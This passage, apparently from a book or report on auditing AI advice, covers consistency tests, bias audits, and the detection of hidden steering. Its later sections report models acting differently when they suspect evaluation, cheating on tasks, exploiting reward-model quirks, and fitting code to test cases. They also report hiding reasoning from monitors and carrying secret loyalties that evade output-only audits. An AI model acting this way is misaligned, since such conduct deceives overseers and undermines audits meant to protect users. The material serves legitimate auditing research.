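Prediction-powered inference works best without an answer key, because it can estimate the share of memos that a particular group of lawyers would call defensible, whether or not the advice is correct. In the example, the 74 per cent might be an average of 84 per cent among employers' lawyers and 64 per cent among employees' lawyers. The auditor could find this out by giving each group 100 of the 200 memos and correcting the AI ratings separately for the two groups. Each margin of error would grow from about 5 to about 7 points, but the auditor would learn that they judge the system differently.

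Auditors can also use disagreement between AI models to decide where to send experts. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models analyse 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about what shops must stock if they accept federal food assistance. All four identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with average accuracies of 93 to 96 per cent. But when they named each comment's main argument, one model produced an average of 137 themes and another 237. Officials who read a summary by theme could therefore get a different picture of public opinion depending on the model, and the accuracy scores would not have revealed this.

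Some of that difference was only in vocabulary. When Najera and colleagues also gave the models 17 categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They think the categories hid these disagreements instead of resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments had to go into a single category. They recommend sending people the comments on which models disagree.

Giving people only the comments on which the models disagree would save a lot of reading, but models can agree because they all miss the same thing. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a person labelled each comment, then saw the models' labels and could revise their own. The revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had suggested. An auditor should therefore also give people a random sample of the comments on which the models agree.

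## Testing whether the advice is consistent across matched cases

An auditor may not know whether a court would enforce the engineer's contract, but does know that the answer shouldn't depend on the engineer's first name. If the AI system answers yes for one name and no for another, the auditor has found a fault using two queries, without consulting a panel of lawyers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output they can't work out independently.

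In most consistency tests the two answers should match. In some they should differ, and related forecasts should obey the rules of probability.

| Test | Legal memo | Rent brief | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask 20 times whether a court would enforce the clause | Ask 20 times whether to adopt the cap | The answer stays the same |
| Reword it | Ask whether a court would enforce the clause, then whether it would refuse to | Ask whether to adopt the cap, then whether to reject it | "Yes" becomes "no", but the advice stays the same |
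| Swap the sides | Ask for the company, then for the former employer | Ask for a tenants' union, then for a landlords' association | The forecast of the ruling, or of new building, stays the same |
| Change an irrelevant trait | Change the engineer's name | Change the mayor's party | The answer stays the same |
| Change a decisive fact | Under a two-year ban, the engineer left 18 months ago, then 30 months ago | State law allows rent caps, then forbids them | The advice changes |
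| Compare related forecasts | Ask for the chance that the court enforces the clause and the chance that it doesn't | Ask for the chance that permits fall by at least 5 per cent, then by at least 10 | The first pair adds up to 100 per cent; in the second, the larger fall is no likelier than the smaller |

### Asking the same question again

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a client who asks the same question twice may get different advice. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some commercial models still give varying answers when it is set to zero, perhaps because different servers round numbers differently.

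The best-known test of this in law is in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They took 500 US federal appeals on which one judge had dissented, and had a language model condense each into the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. For each case, they asked three models 20 times each, at temperature zero, which side should win. Claude 3.5 named different winners across its 20 answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

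A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed, so these percentages depend on the number of runs. If a system picks the less common answer 5 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing that answer at least once is 64 per cent in 20 runs and 23 per cent in five.

Those models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The study closest to a repeat is Suttle and Lillis (2026). *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested 20 model set-ups, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models gave their most common answer in 71 to 97 per cent of runs, and the large commercial models did so in 89 to 97 per cent.

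The two studies measured different things, so the difference between their results is not evidence of a big improvement. A system that split its answers 19 to 1 on every question would be unstable on 100 per cent of questions by the first measure and 95 per cent consistent by the second.

### Changing the wording or the order

A system can pass the repetition test and still change its answer when someone rephrases the question. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, 30 questions about contracts, three times in each of four request formats. The model gave the same answers when an identical request was repeated, but one change of format altered its answers to 8 of the 30 questions.

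US judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text, and at least one has consulted chatbots on whether "landscaping" includes installing a trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such answers depend on phrasing by putting 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine wordings each. The model's verdict was the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

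The test was harsh. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, which would confuse many people. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts agreed in only a third of cases. Most of the models were small, the strongest was GPT-4, and the researchers read each verdict from the probabilities of the first word instead of letting the model reason. The result is therefore weak evidence of the error rate of a current legal product. There is still a practical concern, because a lawyer can keep rephrasing a question until the answer suits the client.

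Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order in which the models read the two parties and their arguments. This changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the model. Some of those changes would have happened without the reversal, because a model's answers can vary between identical runs. If a model gives its most common answer with probability s, two identical runs disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). The table applies this formula to each model's average consistency, which gives the highest rate of disagreement that random variation could produce.

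| Model | Most common answer | Two identical runs would differ | Winner changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | Up to 6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | Up to 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | Up to 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | Up to 40% | 58% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that order mattered beyond random variation for almost every model. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but random variation alone could explain Gemini's 11 per cent. Their baseline for random variation is rough because it comes from prompts without the parties' arguments. An auditor can get a better one by running the original order twice.

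*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often four models changed their verdicts on who was at fault in 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts. Simply repeating the question changed 4 to 13 per cent of verdicts. Superficial edits to the accounts changed 7.5 per cent, which is within that range, but retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. An auditor of legal advice could run a similar test by giving the system a company director's first-person account of a dispute, then a neutral summary of the same dispute.

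Auditors should test separately whether a model changes its advice when a user objects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11 per cent of trials when Suttle and Lillis gave it the facts with an argument against its earlier verdict, and in 55 per cent when the same sort of argument came as a user's reply to that verdict. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict slightly less often when the argument came as a reply, in 11 per cent of trials rather than 17. A client who objects to a memo may therefore get a different one without giving a better reason.

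### Swapping the sides and changing names

The company and the former employer could both ask the system about the engineer's contract. Each may want the strongest argument for its own side, and the system can properly write both. But if it tells the company there is a 30 per cent chance that the court will enforce the clause, and tells the former employer 60 per cent on the same facts, it is tailoring at least one forecast to please. Similarly, tenants and landlords may need different recommendations because they want different things, but the system should give them the same forecast of building permits.

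In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios involving breaches of international law, such as war crimes, and reversed which country was the aggressor. An AI grader scored the difference between the two analyses from 0 to 15. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers included fictional countries and real ones with no recent conflict as controls. For all seven open models, the difference was 0.50 to 2.11 points larger for countries in conflict or political tension than for the controls. For some models, much of this increase came from refusing the task or rejecting the scenario for only one of the two countries.

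A swap is a fair test only if nothing relevant changes along with the name. Countries have signed different treaties, so Abboud and colleagues fixed the legal assumptions in advance. An auditor who replaces "California" with "Texas" in the engineer's case also changes the governing law and should expect a different answer.

In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko asked models including GPT-4 for advice about named people, such as how much to offer a seller for a car. The advice was least favourable for names common among Black women. Including a relevant number in the question, such as a standard price, largely removed the gap, so an auditor should test questions with and without such figures.

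Developers more often publish scores on a quiz called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One of its questions mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks who was forgetful, but gives no information that would settle it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" to all questions of this kind. That is reassuring about crude stereotypes, but the quiz does not test whether the system advises women to accept smaller settlements.

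To test for gender bias, an auditor could submit 400 employment disputes twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose that in 40 disputes the system advises only one of the two to accept the employer's offer. If these differences were random, it would be the woman in about 20 of them. If it is the woman in 30, the system is probably biased, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 450 audits. The total of 40 alone would not show whether the system was biased or just inconsistent.

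### Changing a fact that should matter

A system that ignored the facts would pass every test so far, so the auditor also has to change a fact that should change the advice. It is hard to do this without changing anything else that matters. *PROSE* (2026) instructs a language model to turn a guilty defendant's case into an innocent one by altering a single element of the offence. The rewritten facts must not introduce another defence, and if the defendant committed several acts that would each support the charge, the change has to cover all of them. Likewise, if the engineer signed two contracts, both bans must have expired in the changed version.

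An auditor can also keep the facts of a case fixed and change the law the model is asked to apply. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) did this with human-rights cases, asking models about one article of the European Convention and then another. The correct verdict can differ between articles. For example, prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters may violate the right to private life without committing torture. In the main comparison, changing the article changed the verdict in 31 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while rewording the question changed it in 14 to 23 per cent, so the article had an effect beyond that of rewording.

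The same facts can violate both articles or neither, so a model may be right to give the same verdict under each. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the court had found exactly one of the two articles violated, and still found that models named the right article much more reliably than they adjusted their verdicts to fit it. These were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and each comparison used about 30 cases. An auditor can therefore encounter a memo that cites the governing rule correctly but whose conclusion depends little on it.

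Reading a single memo, however carefully, cannot show whether the advice is consistent across matched cases. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof of this for data analysis. Two systems can produce identical work on the original evidence but react differently when the evidence changes, and a grader who sees only the original work has to give both the same score.

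Zhang and Li tested newer systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 biology questions, each with a dataset that supported the answer. Some of their edits to the data left the evidence intact, some removed it, and some reversed it so that it supported another answer. The Claude systems answered 95 per cent of questions correctly with the original data and still answered 83 per cent correctly with no data. Only 41 per cent of their answers were correct, responded to the evidence being removed, and switched to the other answer when the evidence was reversed.

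Prior knowledge seems to have been the main obstacle to following the reversed evidence. When the researchers replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed that evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The systems could analyse the data but often stuck to what they had learned in training. That isn't always a fault, since a biologist would also be suspicious of a dataset that contradicted a textbook. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

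An auditor of the rent brief could similarly give the system a table in which permits rise after a cap, with the city's name removed. A good economist might still expect caps to reduce building because of studies elsewhere, but would have to mention the table and explain why it didn't change the forecast. A brief that cited the table as evidence that caps reduce building would fail the test.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

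Suppose the system gives a 60 per cent chance that the court will enforce the clause and, when asked separately, a 55 per cent chance that it won't. These add up to 115 per cent. Taking 7.5 points off each gives 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, and the corrected pair is better however the court rules:

| | Squared errors, original pair | Squared errors, corrected pair |
|---|---|---|
| Court enforces the clause | 0.40² + 0.55² = 0.463 | 0.475² + 0.475² = 0.451 |
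| Court refuses | 0.60² + 0.45² = 0.563 | 0.525² + 0.525² = 0.551 |

The auditor has shown, without waiting for a ruling, that the forecasts could be improved. Few available tests of legal advice are this conclusive.

Longer chains of forecasts offer more chances to find a contradiction. Say the rent brief gives a 40 per cent chance that interest rates will rise, an 80 per cent chance that permits will fall if rates rise, and a 50 per cent chance that permits will fall if rates don't rise. The overall chance of a fall in permits must then be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62 per cent. If the brief's summary gives 45 per cent, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, although the auditor can't tell which. The auditor should ask for each forecast in a new conversation, because otherwise the system may make the last number fit the others.

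Paleka and colleagues found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that models whose forecasts contradicted each other less also tended to be more accurate. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A system that gave a 90 per cent chance of rain and a 10 per cent chance of no rain in the Sahara every day would be consistent, because the two add up to 100 per cent, but its forecasts would be inaccurate.

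### What a failure proves

When questions have only one right answer, an auditor can use contradictions to calculate a minimum error rate. If rewording changes the verdict on 20 per cent of the questions, at least 10 per cent of the answers across both wordings are wrong, because each conflicting pair contains at least one wrong answer. The auditor still needs experts to find out which answers are wrong.

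Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one. A system that gives its most common answer to yes-or-no questions 93 per cent of the time can be right at most 93 per cent of the time, but could be right as little as 7 per cent. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on all 138 insurance disputes in the plainest wording, so they would have looked perfectly consistent if the questions had been repeated. Qwen-3.5-9B gave the same answer all 12 times to each of 20 contract questions, and was wrong on four of them. On the split appeals, Claude 3.5 was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but matched the court's decision about as often (53 per cent against 54).

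A system can pass every repetition test and still have a steady bias. If it resolves each doubtful contract in favour of the employer, it will do so 20 times out of 20, whatever names or wording the auditor uses. The auditor may be able to find that bias only by comparing many different cases or by looking inside the model.

### When inconsistency is acceptable

In the split appeals, an unstable answer may not be a mistake, because the judges disagreed too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave to the arguments, for instance on whether a restriction on advertising went further than necessary.

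Even when either side could be argued well, people expect there to be a reason for choosing one over the other. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had decided a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Similarly, an AI shouldn't give two companies with identical contracts opposite advice because they asked on different days.

When a question is close, the system should report that it is. Twenty memos that all put the chance of winning at about 50 per cent are consistent, even if they differ on which side has the slight edge. If ten memos predict a clear win and ten a clear loss, every client gets false confidence. An auditor should therefore compare how certain each memo sounds with how often the conclusion changes when the question is repeated, and treat confident but unstable advice as the serious failure.

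Forcing the system to pick one side and stick to it could make matters worse. If 1,000 workers ask an evenly balanced question, a coin toss would favour about 500 of them, while a system trained to be consistent might give all 1,000 the unfavourable answer.

### Even-handedness in politics

Developers have applied swap tests most systematically to politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering one side more fully. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower being better. The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions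 biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides. One pair covers Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader checked whether both responses had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, so the test has little room left to separate the leading models.

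These scores depend on what the grader counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

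The scores also depend on the language of the questions and who seems to be asking them. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria in several languages and found that neutrality varies between them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models adapt their political answers to the kind of person they infer is testing them. It also finds that the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, has 36 right-leaning statements and only 20 left-leaning ones, so somebody who agreed with everything would score as right-leaning. Models still score as left-leaning, so this imbalance can't explain their result.

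A deeper objection is that treating two sides alike is itself a contested standard. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines "no bias" in its grading instructions as symmetric treatment of a left-leaning and a right-leaning topic. But if eight out of ten good studies found that rent caps reduce building, a brief that gave each side two equally persuasive pages would score well and mislead the council. OpenAI partly avoids this by penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, but then somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The choice of sides also matters, because a test built around the two main US parties leaves out a tenants' union that wants the city to own the flats.

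The objection is weaker when an auditor tests for equal effort and equal standards of evidence without requiring equal conclusions. Few people would defend a system that helps landlords draft a letter but refuses to help tenants, or that demands sources from only one side. The auditor can also publish the pairs of cases so that people on either side can object to them.

Good scores may also reflect training for the test. If a developer has trained a model to give symmetric answers, those answers are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model that gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts, although a probe of its internals still detected a partisan lean.

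The law often treats the two sides of a dispute differently. In an ordinary civil case the claimant has to prove the claim, so if the evidence is exactly balanced, the defendant wins. If the auditor swaps the parties' names in such a case, the advice should favour whoever is now the defendant, and an auditor who counted that as bias would be penalising the system for stating the law correctly.

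## When outputs are not enough: looking inside the model

Suppose two AI systems each write memos on 1,000 employment contracts, and a panel finds every memo defensible. When a question is close, the first system chooses the answer whose supporting arguments seem slightly stronger. The second chooses the answer that favours employers, because its developer sells mainly to them. The second system is engaged in hidden steering, which means systematically favouring some interest or view while staying within the range of defensible answers.

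Even a very careful lawyer couldn't tell the systems apart by reading the memos one at a time, because the first system could have written any of the second one's memos. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because two explanations predict the same evidence and closer study of it can't show which is right. The systems differ only in how often they resolve close questions in the employer's favour. An auditor can count that over many cases, but also has to know to check for a bias towards employers, and how often an unbiased system would favour them.

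### How many cases it takes

Say an untilted system would favour the employer in exactly half of the close cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a tilt, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the auditor needs about

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

cases, where p₀ is the untilted rate and p₁ is the rate at which this system favours employers.

| System favours the employer in | Close cases needed |
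|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 70% | 47 |

If only one memo in five deals with a close question, the auditor has to collect about 3,900 memos to get 780 useful ones. Including the clear cases in the analysis requires even more memos, because they dilute the tilt. A system that favours employers in 55 per cent of close cases and 50 per cent of clear ones favours them in 51 per cent overall, and the auditor would need 19,600 memos to detect that tilt.

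An auditor also needs more cases when they don't know which interest to look for. If they run 20 independent tests for different tilts (towards employers, towards large firms, towards one political party and so on), they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence in each test, which raises the number of cases needed to detect a 55 per cent tilt from 780 to about 1,490.

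A narrow tilt is even harder to detect. Suppose the system always sides with the employer when the contract comes from a software company but is otherwise neutral, and 2 per cent of close cases involve software companies. The system then favours the employer in 51 per cent of close cases, so the auditor again needs 19,600 cases. An auditor who already suspected a tilt towards software companies would need only six cases involving them. If all six answers favoured the employer, chance would be a poor explanation, because a neutral system would give six answers in the same direction only once in 32 tries on average.

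### The missing baseline

The 50 per cent baseline was convenient, but nobody has established it for employment contracts. If the system favours the employer in 550 of 1,000 close cases, a baseline of 50 per cent makes that strong evidence of a tilt towards employers, while a baseline of 60 per cent makes it about equally strong evidence of a tilt towards employees. The right baseline depends on which contracts are in the sample and how the law treats each side.

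Court rulings are a poor source for a comparison rate, because the disputes that reach a ruling are unrepresentative. A panel of lawyers can supply a rate, but it will depend on the mix of employers' and employees' lawyers and will have sampling error. If the lawyers decide one set of cases and the AI system another, the auditor needs about 1,565 cases in each set to detect a difference between rates of 50 and 55 per cent. Comparing the system with its rivals shows whether it is unusual, but they could all share the same bias.

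Swapping a man's name for a woman's avoids the problem, because the expected difference in advice is zero. The auditor can't assume that for employers and employees, who have different legal duties. The rent brief is even harder to audit, because people disagree about how often a fair adviser should side with tenants, which is partly why the question is contested.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. They compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The comparison helps clarify what statistics can contribute here. Once someone decides that a system favouring employers in 50 per cent of close cases counts as untilted, the auditor can calculate how much evidence would overturn that presumption. The auditor can't use the calculation to decide whether the figure should have been 50 or 60 per cent.

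### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that the system answers an auditor as it would answer a client. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people behave differently when they know somebody is studying them. The paper suggests that a model might also behave differently when tested, for example to improve its chances of deployment or to avoid retraining that would change its values.

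The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warned about this in December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

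A model can wonder whether it is being tested and then answer as usual, so the 96 per cent isn't a rate of spoiled tests. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each test transcript, and an AI grader scores how far the readouts connect a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice. The grader found such a connection in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But these figures don't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

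To find that out, a tester can change what the model is told about the situation and keep everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that invites cheating, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one very obvious trap, so the size of the drop may not carry over to legal advice. An auditor who sees only outputs could also run this test, because it requires only queries.

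Disguising the test is harder. Every model AISI tested could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from records of real use when asked. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

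Even a partial change in behaviour during testing could undermine an audit for hidden steering. Suppose the system favours employers in 60 per cent of close cases for real clients, but in only 52 per cent when it classifies a case as a likely test. An auditor who collected 195 answers, a sample chosen to detect the 60 per cent rate, would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting any tilt.

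### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues object to output-only audits because a system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss problems that only unusual inputs trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those tests without changing its underlying reasoning. Casper and colleagues compare an output-only audit to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code.

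With full access to a model's internals, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, and so find inputs that cause bad outputs much faster than by trial and error. The auditor can also trace an answer to the parts of the model that produced it, or train the model further to see whether dormant abilities appear.

Developers worry that letting auditors look inside a model would leak their secrets. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without copying the model, or having them work in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks.

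Cen and Alur first point to the strength of the evidence that querying a system provides. If a deployed system tells women to accept smaller settlements, nobody can dispute that the answer came from that system. Evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive, because the auditor has to infer from it how the system will behave. Querying also works on any kind of model and is easy enough to repeat after every update. Auditors can also do it before release, using hypothetical cases.

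They accept that querying can't show whether the developer followed good practice and recommend further access where the question requires it. They doubt that auditors will often need access to the entire development process, since a procedure that auditors can apply widely can't be tailored to every system.

The software-company example suggests how the two positions could fit together. Answers to 780 well-chosen questions would be better evidence of a tilt than a readout from the internals, which somebody could misinterpret. But the auditor might learn from the internals to look at software companies, which would save 19,000 queries. Researchers can test whether this works in practice.

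### Planting an aim and looking for it

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can check the auditors' findings against the aim they trained in, whereas a real audit of contested advice has no known answer to check against.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automatic grader that scores answers but has quirks. Marks and colleagues taught a model a list of these quirks and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited others it had only read about. They trained it not to admit this, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

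Three of the four teams succeeded. They could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams used a mixture of internal analysis, unusual prompts and data searches. Their success is limited evidence for deeper access, because only one team lacked it. The successful teams also had both the internals and the training data, so the game can't show how much the internals contributed by themselves.

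In a different game, published in December 2025, AISI tested ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to outputs alone was not enough to identify these models in that game.

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine, all from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. Some learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

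The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
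| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which alters the model's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The tool that has the model write the user's messages shows why they can work. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the tool made these models write as the user, they wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator guessed the behaviour from that. The investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two such models, and no tool that used the internals helped on those two.

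Honesty steering, which pushes the model's activations in a direction that researchers associate with honest answers, gave worse results than no steering. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

This supports Cen and Alur more than Casper and colleagues, but with large reservations. An auditor with only a chat window couldn't use the three best tools, because ordinary products don't let people remove the chat format or write the start of an answer. The gains also came mostly from models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

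All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would have accused a system with no hidden aim. A real auditor would need to know that before publishing an accusation. Allowing the investigator ten guesses was also generous. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours researchers add in a short burst of extra training may leave clearer traces than a bias that builds up gradually.

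*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) deals with the situation in the software-company example. It defines a secret loyalty as a measurable rise over a baseline, under particular conditions, in the probability of outputs that favour one actor. With the vaguest hints, its auditors knew only to look for a hidden objective; with more specific ones, they knew that it was a loyalty, and then whom the model favoured. An auditor of commercial advice usually starts with about as little information as the vaguest hints gave. As the title states, narrow secret loyalties can evade audits that examine only outputs.

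### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, to predict something, such as whether the model is lying. Researchers collect activations from answers they have labelled honest or dishonest, and the probe learns which combination of numbers separates the two groups.

Probes can be accurate on the kind of answers they learned from. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in their test sets when set to falsely flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. But most of its alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 answers are deceptive. The probe would catch 95 of them and also flag 999 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

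For hidden steering, the harder part is getting the labels. An auditor training a probe to detect a tilt towards employers needs memos already marked as tilted or untilted, and an auditor who had such memos would have less need for the probe. The auditor can create labelled memos by instructing the system to favour employers in half of them, then compare the activations from the two halves. But the probe may then learn to recognise the instruction, which would be absent if the tilt came from training.

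A probe can still give auditors a reason to try other prompts when the answers alone wouldn't. In *The Neutral Mask*, for example, a probe detected a partisan lean behind balanced answers. Because none of those answers were slanted, the result doesn't show that any user received slanted advice.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which finds only what its makers trained it to find, a sparse autoencoder can, in principle, show an auditor something nobody thought to look for. It is a second neural network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on text about court deadlines and another on flattery. The network learns the features without labels, and people or AI models name them afterwards by looking at the passages that activate them.

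In *AuditBench*, the investigator saw which autoencoder features were most active while the model answered 50 general questions. Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit overall. On one of the models, however, the investigator found the scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat. In the autoencoder runs, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, then asked about AI policy.

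Eight failures in 16 is still a high error rate. On the same model, two of the output-only tools succeeded 15 times out of 16, and an activation oracle, another method that reads the internals, succeeded 14 times. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to describe activations in words.

An investigator can also fail to use a helpful feature. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder displayed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating. A human auditor, or a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, might have done better.

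In the employment example, a feature for "employer" would be active in nearly every memo whether or not the system was tilted, because all the contracts involve employers. So the auditor would have to show that the feature affects the conclusion.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easier to read than activations, although developers often show users only a summary. If a model wrote "the client is an employer, so lean towards enforcement", the auditor would have direct evidence of steering. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that the text is useful if it lets a reader tell what matters about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm, even if it doesn't describe everything the model computed.

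An auditor learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence most of the time. Both models are old, so the rates may be different for newer ones.

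Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it unprompted.

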